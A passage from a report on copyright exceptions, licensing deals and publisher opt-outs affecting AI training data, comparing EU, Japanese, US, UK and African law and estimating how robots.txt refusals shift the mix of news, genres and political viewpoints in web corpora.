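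Under official guidance from 2024, the exception doesn't cover additional training on a small set of one creator's works if the developer wants the model to output the creative expression those works share. Harm to a market for databases compiled for analysis is another limit. A robots.txt ban on AI crawlers can matter here because it may be a sign that the owner plans to sell such a database, but it does little for a site with no such plan.

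Yamada calls the Japanese system "especially extractive". A translator has almost no way to find out whether a developer trained on her work, or to refuse. She may also be unable to sue, because commercial translators usually sign over their copyright to the client. Yamada proposes adding an opt-out and a duty of transparency to Japanese law.

Section 244 of Singapore's 2021 Copyright Act has a similar effect, with more precise conditions. Anyone with lawful access to a work, including a commercial developer, may copy it for computational data analysis, which the Act defines to include using works as examples to improve a computer program. A contract can't remove this right, but bypassing a paywall makes the access unlawful. The developer may share its copies only so that others can check the results or collaborate on research. A Singaporean group could therefore train a model under this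 section but not publish its corpus. Article 30-4 is broader on sharing because it permits use "by any means", which can cover passing a dataset to another developer for analysis.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

American law has no exception for text and data mining, and developers rely on fair use. To decide whether a use is fair, a court considers its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Whether the copyright owner opted out or stayed silent is not one of these factors. The Supreme Court wrote in 1994 that a refusal of permission does not count against a use that is otherwise fair.

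In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge did not extend this finding to the pirated copies that Anthropic had kept in a central library, and Anthropic later settled with the authors. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge limited the ruling to the evidence before the court and warned that large numbers of competing machine-written works could defeat a fair use defense in other cases.

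A third case went against the developer, Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research tool on summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. A court in Delaware rejected Ross's fair use defence, and Yamada reports that a federal appeals court affirmed the decision in September 2026. Ross's tool did not generate text, and it competed directly with Westlaw. The three rulings are compatible if market harm counts most. The Supreme Court has not ruled on training, and other cases are pending, including the *New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI.

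British law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research, and contract terms cannot prevent this. A company that trains a model in Britain therefore needs a licence, and a rightsholder's silence counts as refusal. In December 2024 the government proposed a European-style exception with an opt-out. Musicians, writers and publishers objected, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

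The restriction applies to copying in Britain, but developers can train elsewhere. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court held that the finished model was not an "infringing copy", because it did not store the pictures. Getty won permission to appeal on that point.

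### African copyright laws

Copyright statutes in English-speaking Africa mostly descend from British law and use fair dealing, which allows copying only if it is fair and for a listed purpose. Few list computer analysis, so a research group has to justify training a model under a purpose that legislators wrote for people reading and quoting.

Kenya's 2001 Act allows some copying for scientific research, private use, criticism or review, and the reporting of current events, and requires acknowledgement of the source. A university in Nairobi can argue that building a language model is scientific research. The argument is weaker if the university copies entire sites, keeps the copies indefinitely or publishes them for others to use. A dataset can include the source of each of several million pages, but it is unclear how a trained model would acknowledge them.

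South Africa's 1978 Copyright Act has an exception for research or private study by the person who uses the work, which fits a scholar better than a consortium building a shared corpus. The Copyright Amendment Bill would replace the Act's list of permitted purposes with American-style fair use, under which the purposes are open-ended and courts weigh several factors. Parliament passed the bill in February 2024. The President doubted that it was constitutional and referred it to the Constitutional Court, which heard the case in May 2025. The 1978 rules govern training until the bill takes effect. Publishers sought payment separately, through the competition authority's inquiry into news and digital platforms.

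Nigeria's Copyright Act 2022, which the President signed in March 2023, permits fair dealing "for purposes such as" private use, parody, non-commercial research and private study, criticism and news reporting. The words "such as" mean that other purposes can qualify, and the Act requires courts to weigh four factors much like those in American fair use law. A Nigerian university therefore has a reasonable case for training a non-commercial model. A start-up would have to persuade a court that commercial training is fair and resembles the listed purposes, and its case is weaker because the Act expressly limits the research purpose to non-commercial work.

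Kenya and Zambia may soon change their laws too. EIFL's *Kenya and Zambia consult on copyright* reports that both countries held public consultations in 2026 on a new Copyright and Related Rights Bill. EIFL, which works with libraries in developing countries, responded to both in March. The effect on language research will depend largely on whether the final acts add an exception for computer analysis, and whether that exception covers publishing a corpus as well as copying for one's own use.

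A company training a model in Tokyo has few of these worries. Article 30-4 lets it copy the same Swahili and Hausa pages in full, keep them as long as the analysis requires, pass them to another developer for the same purpose and sell the resulting model. It doesn't have to be a research body or show that its purpose is non-commercial. A Kenyan or Nigerian group would have to defend most of those steps as fair, and few such groups can afford a lawsuit to find out whether a court would agree.

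### A Hausa news site in four legal systems

Suppose a newspaper in Kano, in northern Nigeria, has published 20,000 articles in Hausa on an open website. The site has no robots.txt file or terms of service, and the newspaper's editors have never thought about AI. A company wants to train a language model on all of the articles.

If the company copies the articles in Germany, Article 4 applies. The company may train on them because they are open to everyone, which should make the access lawful, and the newspaper has not reserved its rights. The EU right for press publishers does not help the newspaper, because it belongs only to publishers established in a member state.

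Suppose the newspaper adds a sentence in Hausa that forbids AI training. If German courts decide that natural language is machine-readable because software can understand it, the company will have to look for such sentences. But software understands Hausa less well than German, so the opt-out might fail even though it would work in German. A robots.txt rule would be safer, as long as it names the company's crawler or applies to all crawlers.

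If the company copies the text in Japan, it may train under Article 30-4, and neither the Hausa sentence nor a robots.txt rule is likely to change that. The newspaper would have a stronger case if it planned to sell its archive as a dataset for analysis.

In the United States, the company would have to defend its copying as fair use. News articles are largely factual, which favours the company, but copying them in full favours the newspaper. Much would depend on whether the copying harmed the market for the articles, which a newspaper that has never licensed its archive may find hard to show. Because the newspaper is foreign, it could sue without registering the articles at the US Copyright Office. But without timely registration it could not claim statutory damages, which a court awards without proof of loss, and damages for its actual losses might not cover a lawyer's fee.

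A Nigerian start-up that copies the articles in Nigeria has no clear permission. The Act contains no rule like Article 4, so the newspaper's silence doesn't make the copying lawful. The start-up can ask the newspaper for permission, which is probably feasible in this case, or copy the articles and hope a court would find the dealing fair. It has the most obvious interest in a good Hausa model, yet it faces more legal doubt over the same 20,000 articles than a company in Berlin or Tokyo does.

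### Whether broad exceptions help low-resource languages

Supporters of broad exceptions first point to the cost of getting permission. A large developer can employ people to negotiate licences, while a university group with a small grant can't trace the owners of several thousand websites, many of them defunct. Szpunar also accepts, as Schrepel notes, that individual licensing would involve considerable transaction costs. Project DISCO, a technology-industry publication, calls the burden a "compliance tax" that would fall hardest on start-ups and small firms. The publication has an interest in free training data, but its argument about smaller developers doesn't depend on that interest.

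A copyright owner who is easy to find can still refuse permission. Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, used a collection of translated texts from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, which was among the few sources of parallel text for many of those languages. The site's terms prohibited mining. When the researchers asked for permission, the organisation refused, and they lost access to the collection. A developer working in English could have used other texts, but for some African languages the main alternative was to pay for new translations.

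The objection to broad exceptions is that they give everyone the same freedom, and foreign companies have far more computing power to use it. A company abroad can train on speakers' text without paying them, then sell them access to the model. Yamada makes a related argument about translators, whose work developers can analyse for free because nobody reads it for enjoyment. He distinguishes between open models that anyone can download, such as No Language Left Behind, and proprietary ones that users must pay to access. Both are trained on translators' work, but speakers of low-resource languages can freely use only the open ones.

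Requiring licences would not necessarily solve the problem. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, written about the Google case, warns that a rash decision could push Europe into a licensing economy in which multinationals from outside Europe provide AI as a service. That economy might still lack creators' consent and a fair division of the revenue. The risk is greater for countries whose publishers have less to sell.

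A country can't choose who copies its text, though the two sides often argue as if it could. A strict law in Nigeria restricts copying in Nigeria, so it mainly affects Nigerian universities and start-ups. A foreign company can copy the same pages under Japanese law. A strict law therefore does little to keep community text out of foreign models, but it can make local models harder to build. A research exception that also let groups share their corpora would reduce that disadvantage and give foreign companies little they don't already have.

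A copyright exception determines only whether copying is lawful. It doesn't provide money to keep a newspaper publishing in Hausa, and it doesn't give a say to communities that want to set conditions on how others use their language. Some of these communities now try to set those conditions through their own licences.

### Compulsory licences

A compulsory licence lets developers use protected text without consent but makes them pay a rate that a public body sets. The most developed proposal is India's. In December 2025 a government committee recommended a blanket licence for developers to train on all lawfully accessed works, with no opt-out for rightsholders. Developers would pay a share of their revenue only once they commercialised a system, so a university group giving its model away would owe nothing. A central body would collect the money and distribute it through organisations representing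 rightsholders. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked for an exception for text and data mining with an opt-out.

Because owners could not refuse such a licence, developers would not lose newspapers or regions to opt-outs, unless owners blocked access altogether. Speakers of low-resource languages would keep whatever presence they have in the corpus and gain a claim to some money.

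Publishers in languages with little text might not gain much from a fund that pays by the number of tokens. If the fund held $100 million and Hausa accounted for one token in 100,000, all the Hausa publishers in the world would share $1,000. The fund could instead reserve a minimum for each language or pay more for scarce text, but somebody would have to defend that choice against the owners of the other tokens. Payments would also go to copyright holders, who are often not the speakers whose stories and usage the text records.

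European institutions disagree about whether developers should have to pay for copyrighted content. According to CEPA, a think tank, the European Parliament has been exploring whether to force developers to license it, while the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, insists that training falls under the mining exception. Schrepel notes that Szpunar sees merit in a fixed tariff where transaction costs are high.

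A later opinion suggests that EU law limits compulsory licensing. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) summarises his advice on a Belgian system for negotiating payments to press publishers. Szpunar accepts supervised negotiations and a duty on platforms to share the information needed to set a price. But he says publishers must remain able to refuse the use or allow it for free, and both sides must remain free to end negotiations without a deal. The case concerns the reuse of articles online, not training, so it doesn't rule out a compulsory licence for training. But if the court applied the same reasoning to training, an Indian-style licence without a right to refuse would be hard to reconcile with EU law.

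## Whose text is bought

Developers sometimes pay for text that the law may let them copy for free. A copyright exception doesn't give them access to paywalled articles or digital copies of old newspapers, and in the United States a contract also removes the risk of a lawsuit. One failed offer, reported by the British trade publication Press Gazette, hints at what developers want. In 2024 Mumsnet, a British parenting forum with more than six billion words of discussion, offered to license its content to OpenAI. According to Mumsnet's founder, OpenAI answered that it was more interested in "datasets that are not easily accessible online". A developer with that preference mostly pays for text that its crawler couldn't have collected.

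### What a deal covers

A licensing deal may let the developer train on a publisher's articles, show them in a chatbot's answers, or both. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned, so that it predicts those articles better.

A display licence works through retrieval instead. Suppose somebody asks ChatGPT about yesterday's election in Norway. Search software finds a report in the newspaper VG, whose owner, Schibsted, signed a display deal with OpenAI in 2025. The software passes the report to the model along with the question, and the model summarises the report and links to it. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so if the next user asks with search switched off, the model can't draw on the report.

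A deal that covers only the display of articles can change which newspaper's account users read without changing the model's default cultural perspective. Publishers can also sell display and training rights separately. Le Monde allowed training in its 2024 deal with OpenAI but excluded it from its 2025 deal with Perplexity.

Some contracts include archives, which may hold decades of text that never appeared on the open web. The Associated Press let OpenAI train on stories going back to 1985. *Time* gave OpenAI access to 101 years of its magazine, but the announced purpose was to answer users' questions.

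### Who has sold

Press Gazette's tracker listed 41 deals by the end of May 2026. Three are for pictures or video. The other 38 divide by the publishers' home countries as follows, if Reuters counts as British:

| Publishers in the entry | Entries | Entries that clearly cover training |
|---|---|---|
| At least one American | 25 | 3 |
| British only | 7 | 0 |
| Continental European only | 6 | 2 |

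The American publishers whose deals clearly cover training are the Associated Press and Dotdash Meredith, which signed with OpenAI, and the *New York Times*, which signed with Amazon. The European ones are Germany's Axel Springer, France's Le Monde and Spain's Prisa, which all signed with OpenAI. These publishers write mainly in English, German, French and Spanish. The real number of training deals is probably higher, because some announcements are vague. For example, Reach, a British newspaper group, told staff only that its content "supports" Amazon's Nova model.

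Twelve of the 38 entries include at least one publisher that works mainly in a language other than English. The named publishers from Asia and Latin America appear only in group arrangements with Google and Perplexity, neither of which is a training licence. Google pays for experiments in Google News and for live information in its Gemini app. Perplexity shares advertising revenue when its answers draw on a publisher's work.

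Of the 38 deals, 37 are for news and magazines, mainly because that is what Press Gazette follows. The exception is with Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis and received an initial fee of more than $10 million from Microsoft. Outside its list of news deals, Press Gazette's tracker also describes Google's contract to train on posts from the discussion forum Reddit for about $60 million a year. Book publishers sell training rights too. HarperCollins confirmed in late 2024 that it had licensed some nonfiction titles to an AI company, subject to each author's agreement.

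More publishers outside the English-speaking countries have signed since May. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a public relations firm's list compiled largely from press reports, adds OpenAI deals with two French media groups and two Indian ones. The publisher of the *Times of India* reportedly receives about $5 million a year and the Indian Express Group about $3 million. News Corp's deal with OpenAI is worth more than $250 million over five years, about ten times as much per year as the *Times of India* publisher's. Both Indian groups also publish newspapers in Hindi and Marathi, but the reported terms don't mention them.

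These counts can show who sells text, but not how much is sold. One entry may cover a single magazine or several hundred newspapers, and only about a fifth of the deals on Everything-PR's list have a dollar figure. Other deals never appear on any list. The chief executive of Thomson Reuters said in 2024 that the company had made "a number" of training deals, without naming the buyers.

Neither list names an African publisher in any language, and no African-language publisher has a publicly known training deal. Some African publishers may belong to large group schemes, such as Google's pilot with more than 400 publications, but those schemes pay for uses other than training. British and American trackers could also miss a small contract in Lagos or Nairobi.

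### Why small archives go unsold

A licensing contract costs money to arrange even when the archive is small. Someone must check who owns the rights to each article, since freelancers and news agencies may have kept theirs. Lawyers must agree on the permitted uses, and engineers must deliver the files in a usable form.

Suppose this work costs $50,000 per contract and an extra article is worth $1 to the developer. An archive of two million articles is then worth $2 million, which leaves $1.95 million for the newspaper and the developer to share. The Kano newspaper from the earlier example has 20,000 articles in Hausa, worth $20,000. The developer won't take them even for free, because the contract would cost $30,000 more than the articles are worth. Under these assumptions, no archive of fewer than 50,000 articles sells.

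When developers buy text only from large publishers, they can exclude a whole language. Suppose one language has ten newspapers with two million articles each, and another has a hundred newspapers with 20,000 each. The second language accounts for 9% of all the articles, but developers would buy nothing written in it.

A Hausa article may, however, be worth more to a developer than another English one, because the developer has so few in Hausa. At $2.50 an article, licensing the Kano archive would just cover the cost of the contract. But a company will pay that price only if it expects to earn the money back from a better Hausa model, and Hausa speakers have less to spend on chatbots than English speakers do.

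The known deals broadly fit this account. Press Gazette cites reports that in 2024 OpenAI was offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year, sums that make little sense for a small archive. One interviewee in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* says OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Some deals are smaller. *Adweek* reported in 2024 that Google was paying a handful of independent publishers five-figure annual sums to test an AI tool, but in return it wanted feedback and a set number of new stories, not an archive.

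Large publishers also have an advantage because they can afford to sue. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* sued OpenAI in August 2025, and Everything-PR reports that the case ended in a commercial agreement the following May. If developers pay partly to avoid lawsuits, cheaper contracts alone won't help a newspaper that seems unlikely to sue.

An archive that no developer has licensed may still be in the training data. A developer operating in Japan, for example, can copy the open website of a newspaper in Kano without paying the newspaper. Licensing skews the training data most when text is behind a paywall or offline, or when a developer trains only on licensed text.

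### Selling together

Small publishers can share the cost of a contract. If ten newspapers the size of the one in Kano sold their archives together, they would have $200,000 worth of articles to sell and only one $50,000 contract to pay for. The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 American publishers, has arranged two such deals that members can join. Its president says the deals help AI companies reduce transaction costs. But under one deal, ProRata pays publishers when its search engine uses their articles in answers. Everything-PR describes the other deal, with Bria, as covering retrieval as well. Neither deal appears to put small newspapers' articles into a training corpus.

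A group also needs a willing buyer. DPCMO, which represents Danish publishers, says OpenAI declined to negotiate seriously and then refused to talk to a mediator appointed by the Danish government. In February 2026, DPCMO announced a lawsuit over articles that it says OpenAI had already used for training. OpenAI therefore had little new text to gain from a contract, however cheaply the publishers could arrange one.

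Competition authorities can push a reluctant company to negotiate. In July 2026 the French authority ordered Meta to negotiate in good faith with press agencies and publishers (Autorité de la concurrence, *Related rights*, 2026). That dispute is about payment that French law already requires for showing press content on Meta's services. A regulator would find it harder to order payment for training where an exception lets companies train without paying.

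Marketplaces reduce the cost further by replacing negotiation with standard terms. Microsoft has built one that pays publishers each time an AI product uses their content, with its own Copilot assistant as the first buyer. Digiday reports that publishers have also been working through an industry body on a common framework for such payments. But these schemes pay for retrieval, so a publisher earns money only when users ask questions that its articles can answer. A Hausa newspaper would earn little until many people use chatbots in Hausa. Fewer people will do that while the models write poor Hausa, and payments for retrieval don't improve the models.

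Public bodies and charities can pay for text that has little commercial value, because they can count the benefit to speakers. *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) describes grants for health, farming and justice projects in languages, dialects and sign languages that more than 500 million people use. The World Bank, with support from the Gates Foundation, has started a separate effort in Malawi, described in *World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch Initiative to Bring Chichewa Into AI* (Whitehead, 2026). Of all the ways to avoid the negotiation cost, this kind of funding is the most directly aimed at African languages. It may still do little for publishers if the money goes to collecting new data for particular services instead of licensing their archives.

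### The Anthropic settlement

A class action settlement can also pay thousands of copyright owners at once, including people who could never have negotiated alone. In the largest, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion over its library of pirated books. The settlement covers about 480,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each before legal fees. Authors and publishers share the payment for each book.

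A book qualified only if it met all of these conditions:

- It was in the copies of two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, that Anthropic had downloaded.
- It had an ISBN or ASIN, the identifying numbers that the book trade and Amazon use.
- Its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

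The qualifying books amount to about 7% of the more than seven million copies Anthropic had downloaded. Many copies were duplicates, so the share of distinct books was higher, but the registration requirement still excluded a great many titles.

A Nigerian novelist could claim if a New York publisher had registered the American edition in time, because the author's nationality didn't matter. But a novel published only in Nigeria probably didn't qualify, even if Anthropic had downloaded it, because few publishers outside the United States register books there. The owner of an unregistered book, like the Kano newspaper, can't claim statutory damages, so books registered in the United States were worth much more in the lawsuit. A book in Hausa or Yoruba with no American edition had almost no chance of payment.

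The settlement also gave Anthropic no licence to train future models on the books. Anthropic paid for past copying and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The payments therefore show which authors American law can compensate, but they don't directly change what any training corpus contains. They may do so indirectly if other developers now buy books instead of using pirate libraries, because publishers with American catalogues are the easiest to buy from.

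### South Africa's media inquiry

South Africa tried to address the imbalance between publishers and technology companies through competition law. Its Competition Commission opened an inquiry in October 2023 and published the final report in November 2025. The inquiry examined search engines, social media and generative AI, including how chatbots affect the visibility of news and what publishers earn from it (Competition Commission of South Africa, *Publication of the Final Report and Decision*, 2025).

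The provisional report had recommended that Google pay up to R500 million a year, as the Press Council's *Beyond compensation* recounts. After what Makwakwa (2025), in *Competition Commission unveils R688 million media support package*, describes as two months of negotiations, the Commission settled for R688 million, or about $40 million, over five years. That averages R138 million a year, a little over a quarter of the earlier maximum. Markovitz (2025), in *A Pragmatic Win, Not a Structural Fix*, lists the main parts:

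| Part of Google's commitment | Total, millions of rand | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Google News Showcase | 355 | National publishers and the public broadcaster |
| Digital News Transformation Fund | 152 | Small and community media |
| AI Innovation Fund | 135 | Mainstream media |
| Training | 11.6 | The whole industry |

None of these parts is a licence to train language models on South African journalism. Google News Showcase pays for the display of news, and the AI fund supports publishers' own projects. Markovitz points out in *Media and Digital Platforms Inquiry final report* that Google had already promised R114 million of the money for small and community media. Some of the training will be in languages other than English. Markovitz, who directs a think tank that contributed to submissions to the inquiry, defends the settlement as practical because the alternative was years of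 litigation, during which newsrooms would have received nothing.

The Commission required AI companies to offer South African publishers the same controls as they offer in the European Union, including ways to block training and AI summaries. It didn't set up a licensing system or require payment for training data, and left that question to future legislation. It recommended that the trade minister let publishers bargain collectively, which competition law might otherwise treat as price-fixing. An exemption would let isiZulu and Sesotho newspapers, for example, lawfully make a joint offer, but no AI company would have to accept it.

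Publishers may find the controls hard to use. Davis reports in *‘Extraction without compensation’* that fewer than a third of South African news sites block any AI crawler. The Commission responded by making AI companies teach publishers how the controls work.

Elon Musk's companies X and xAI appealed against their obligations. *X talks its way out of tougher CompCom remedies* (Mawson, 2026) reports that they withdrew the appeals in November 2026 after the Commission reduced X's support for publishers from three years to two and made xAI's duties a voluntary undertaking. xAI will run training twice a year on robots.txt and the settings of its chatbot, Grok. X will help publishers earn money on its platform, though the Commission had found that four South African publishers together made only $914.25 from X's revenue-sharing scheme. Technology analyst Arthur Goldstuck saw no win for South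 African media in these terms.

### Meta's terms

In October 2026 Meta proposed revised commercial terms that came close to a licence without negotiation. They would have applied to every business that uses Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp or Messenger through a business account. The main provisions, quoted in the News/Media Alliance's *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), would have let Meta send crawlers to any website associated with the business and use what they collected to "develop" and "improve" its products. A publisher would have accepted the terms by continuing to use its account, and could have refused only by giving up Meta's products for business.

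The first published version of the terms also listed training as a permitted use. Meta removed the word "train" after publishers complained, but a developer could easily describe training a model as developing or improving a product. Meta said the terms were "not about scraping news sites" and that publishers could still block its crawlers through robots.txt. The News/Media Alliance replied that the terms contained no promise to obey robots.txt. It added that publishers need to admit Meta's advertising crawler for their adverts to work, and that the terms don't limit how Meta may use the text this crawler collects.

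A standard contract of this kind needs almost no negotiation, so it could reach the small publishers that individual deals leave out. A community newspaper in Limpopo with a business page on Facebook would grant the same rights as a national daily. Meta could then add text from both to a training corpus, but neither would receive any money, and the smaller newspaper might be unable to leave Facebook because it depends on the site for readers. The terms might also weaken the controls that South Africa's inquiry had just secured, if accepting them counted as permission despite an opt-out.

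Regulators and editors objected before the terms took effect. Meta first postponed them from 30 October to 20 November, then paused them on 28 October to consult industry groups. Two days later, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into whether Meta was abusing a dominant position (CMA, 2026). It had not decided whether Meta broke the law, and its powers cover only the United Kingdom. *Sanef warns Meta could use SA news to train AI* (Patel, 2026) reported on 9 November that, despite the pause, the South African National Editors' Forum still feared Meta would train AI on the country's journalism without paying for it.

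## How refusals change the mix of genres and viewpoints

Few publishers have sold training rights, so most of those that care about AI training can influence a corpus only by refusing. When newspapers withdraw, blogs and online shops make up a larger share of the remaining text, even if they publish nothing new. The size of the shift depends on how much text is withdrawn and how unevenly the withdrawals are spread across sources.

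### Calculating the new shares

To find a source's new share, multiply its old share by the fraction of its text that is still available, then divide by the same product added up over all sources:

```
new share = old share × (1 − refusal rate)
            ÷ sum of [old share × (1 − refusal rate)] over all sources
```

The refusal rate here is the proportion of a source's tokens that an opt-out covers. Take an invented corpus with three sources:

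| Source | Old share | Refusal rate | Left after refusals | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable news | 10% | 55% | 4.5 | 5.1% |
| Unreliable news | 5% | 4% | 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Everything else | 85% | 8% | 78.2 | 89.4% |
| Whole corpus | 100% | 12.5% | 87.5 | 100% |

Reliable news loses almost half its share of the corpus. Unreliable news also loses a little text, but its share rises by about a tenth because the corpus as a whole loses a larger fraction of its text. Any source gains share if its refusal rate is below the corpus average, which is 12.5% in this example. The corpus goes from two tokens of reliable news for each token of unreliable news to slightly less than one.

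The formula also limits how much a source's share of the corpus can grow. If a source refuses nothing, its share is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − average refusal rate), a gain of about 14% here. If refusals cover 5% of a corpus, no source's share can grow by more than about 5%, however unevenly the refusals are distributed. Losses have no such limit, since a genre disappears from the corpus if all of its sources refuse completely.

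All this assumes that refused text disappears from the corpus, though some can remain through crawlers that ignore refusals, copies on other sites and old snapshots. The formula also assumes that filters treat refused and permitted text from the same source alike, and that developers don't give the remaining text extra weight to compensate. The old shares must come from a corpus collected before the refusals. A corpus that Common Crawl collected in 2025 already lacks many sites that block its crawler, so subtracting them would count the same loss twice.

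Refusal rates are the hardest numbers to estimate accurately, because the formula uses a rate per token and most surveys count sites. Lawenda found that, among sites under the same national domain, those on a list of the world's most popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. If a genre's largest sites opt out and its smaller ones don't, a count of sites understates the share of the genre's text that is withdrawn.

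### Which genres refuse

The 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues is a useful baseline because it estimated refusals by token, though its figures are now old. They examined about 4,000 of the largest domains in the corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, along with 10,000 domains drawn at random. They used the Internet Archive to recover the sites' robots.txt files for each month from 2016 to April 2024. They counted a token as restricted if its site fully barred at least one crawler belonging to a major AI developer or web archive.

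By April 2024, restrictions covered 20% to 33% of tokens on the largest domains, depending on the corpus, up from under 3% a year earlier. Across the corpora as a whole, they covered 5% to 7%. News sites accounted for much of the rise. On the largest domains, nearly 45% of news tokens were restricted, up from 3% in 2023. Longpre and colleagues expected crawlers that obeyed these rules to collect less from news sites, forums and social media, and relatively more from online shops and organisations' websites. Fan and colleagues later found a similar shift, from news towards personal blogs.

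Refusals are more common among large domains partly because so many of them are newspapers and magazines. These publications made up half of the 2,000 largest domains but only about 5% of the random sample, where 71% of sites belonged to organisations or individuals.

The audit estimated that news and periodicals supplied 11.5% of C4's tokens and that restrictions covered 5% of the corpus. By the formula, the share of news would fall to 6.8% in the extreme case where every restricted token was news, and blogs would rise only from 23.2% to 24.4%. Refusals on the scale of 2024 could therefore remove up to two fifths of C4's news while barely changing the balance among other genres.

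Terms of service, which restricted about 45% of C4, could have a much larger effect. If developers obeyed all of them, an unrestricted source's share of the dataset could grow by up to 82%, although the 45% estimate has a margin of error of 15 percentage points.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that 10.6% of the million most visited websites completely barred GPTBot in their robots.txt files in September 2025. The rate was above 14% for news and politics sites and for entertainment sites, 9% for education sites and 4% for shopping sites.

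Estimates of the share of news sites that refuse AI crawlers range from about a third to almost four fifths, because researchers survey different sites and define refusal differently. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) covers only leading British and American sites. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) follows 30 large newspaper publishers through archived robots.txt files. *State of Web Access 2026* (Zyte, 2026), from a company that sells web-scraping tools, counts sites that name an AI crawler in a Disallow rule, even if the rule covers only part of the site.

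| Survey | News sites surveyed | What counts as refusal | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 3,668 rated outlets | Barring GPTBot from the whole site | 34% |
| IPTC | About 500 publishers | Barring CCBot from the whole site | 41% |
| Zyte | Newspaper sites | Naming any AI crawler in a Disallow rule | 64% |
| Zhao and Berman | 30 large newspaper publishers | Blocking an OpenAI crawler at some point | About 75% |
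| Tobitt | Almost 100 top UK and US sites | Blocking at least one training crawler | 79% |

The formula works best with the first two rows, because a developer loses only the text that the crawler it relies on, whether its own or another organization's, can't collect. A site counted in the 79% may still allow that crawler.

Some refusals are also temporary. Zhao and Berman saw several publishers lift their blocks in 2024. Their research linked blocking to a loss of visits, but they found no such loss among publishers ranked 101st to 500th by traffic. Large publishers, which hold the most text, may therefore have the strongest reason to lift their blocks.

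### Reliable and unreliable news

Reliable outlets refuse more often than unreliable ones, so refusals reduce the amount of news in the corpus and shift what remains toward unreliable outlets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website that grades outlets on factual reporting and political leaning. They found that 55.4% of outlets with a high rating for factual reporting barred GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those with a mixed rating and 3.7% of those with a low one.

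*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found a similar gap using the same ratings. It compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, which the raters had classed as questionable or conspiratorial and scored low on accuracy and credibility. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023 the figures had been 23% and 4.6%.

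For public corpora, the refusal rates for CCBot matter most. In May 2025, 48.2% of the reputable sites and 3.1% of the misinformation sites refused it. If the same percentages of tokens were lost, the ratio of reputable to misinformation text would fall by almost half, for example from 2:1 to 1.07:1. Changes in the amount of text from other genres wouldn't affect this ratio, because they would change both groups' shares of the corpus by the same factor.

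Reputable sites also tend to be more popular, and popular sites refuse more. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the two groups behaved similarly among the roughly 10,000 most popular websites but differed clearly among less popular ones, so popularity doesn't explain the whole gap.

Robots.txt files may exaggerate how much more open misinformation sites are than reputable ones, at least to some crawlers, because sites can also block crawlers at the network level. When the researchers requested home pages under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked the request. Under another name associated with Anthropic, the rates were 18.0% and 10.2%. Of the 56 misinformation sites that blocked both names, only one also barred both in robots.txt.

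Both studies depend on one organisation's judgement of which outlets are reliable. Its ratings mostly cover English-language media, so the gap may be different in other languages. It also rates each outlet as a whole, and an unreliable site can still publish many accurate articles, such as reports of football results.

### Left, right and centre

Whether refusals push a corpus left or right depends on how one measures a site's politics. Using Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 58.0% of neutral outlets, 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning outlets barred GPTBot. Under the formula, the share of the corpus from neutral outlets would fall the most, and the share from right-leaning outlets would rise the most.

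A second measure uses audiences instead of raters. Earlier researchers had matched Twitter accounts to American voter records and scored each website by whether Democrats or Republicans shared it more. A score of −1 meant only Democrats had shared the site, and +1 meant only Republicans had. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti called sites at or beyond 0.5 in either direction hyperpartisan. Among 15,200 scored sites, 18.5% of those with balanced audiences barred GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of the hyperpartisan left and 7.0% of the hyperpartisan right. On this scale, refusals reduce the centre's share of the sites GPTBot may crawl but barely change the balance between left and right.

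Both measures place the centre where American raters or voters would, so a corpus that moves away from it may not have moved away from the centre of Indian or Brazilian politics. The political gap in the outlet ratings may also partly reflect differences in reliability, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not compare left and right outlets with the same factual rating.

### Whether real corpora have shifted

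FineWeb is built from Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt, and its text is available by snapshot, so researchers can use it to check the effect of refusals in real data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that hyperpartisan sites supplied 27.7% of the tokens in 2020 and 31.0% in 2025. These percentages probably cover only text from sites with a political score, because a few thousand partisan sites could hardly supply over a quarter of an entire web corpus.

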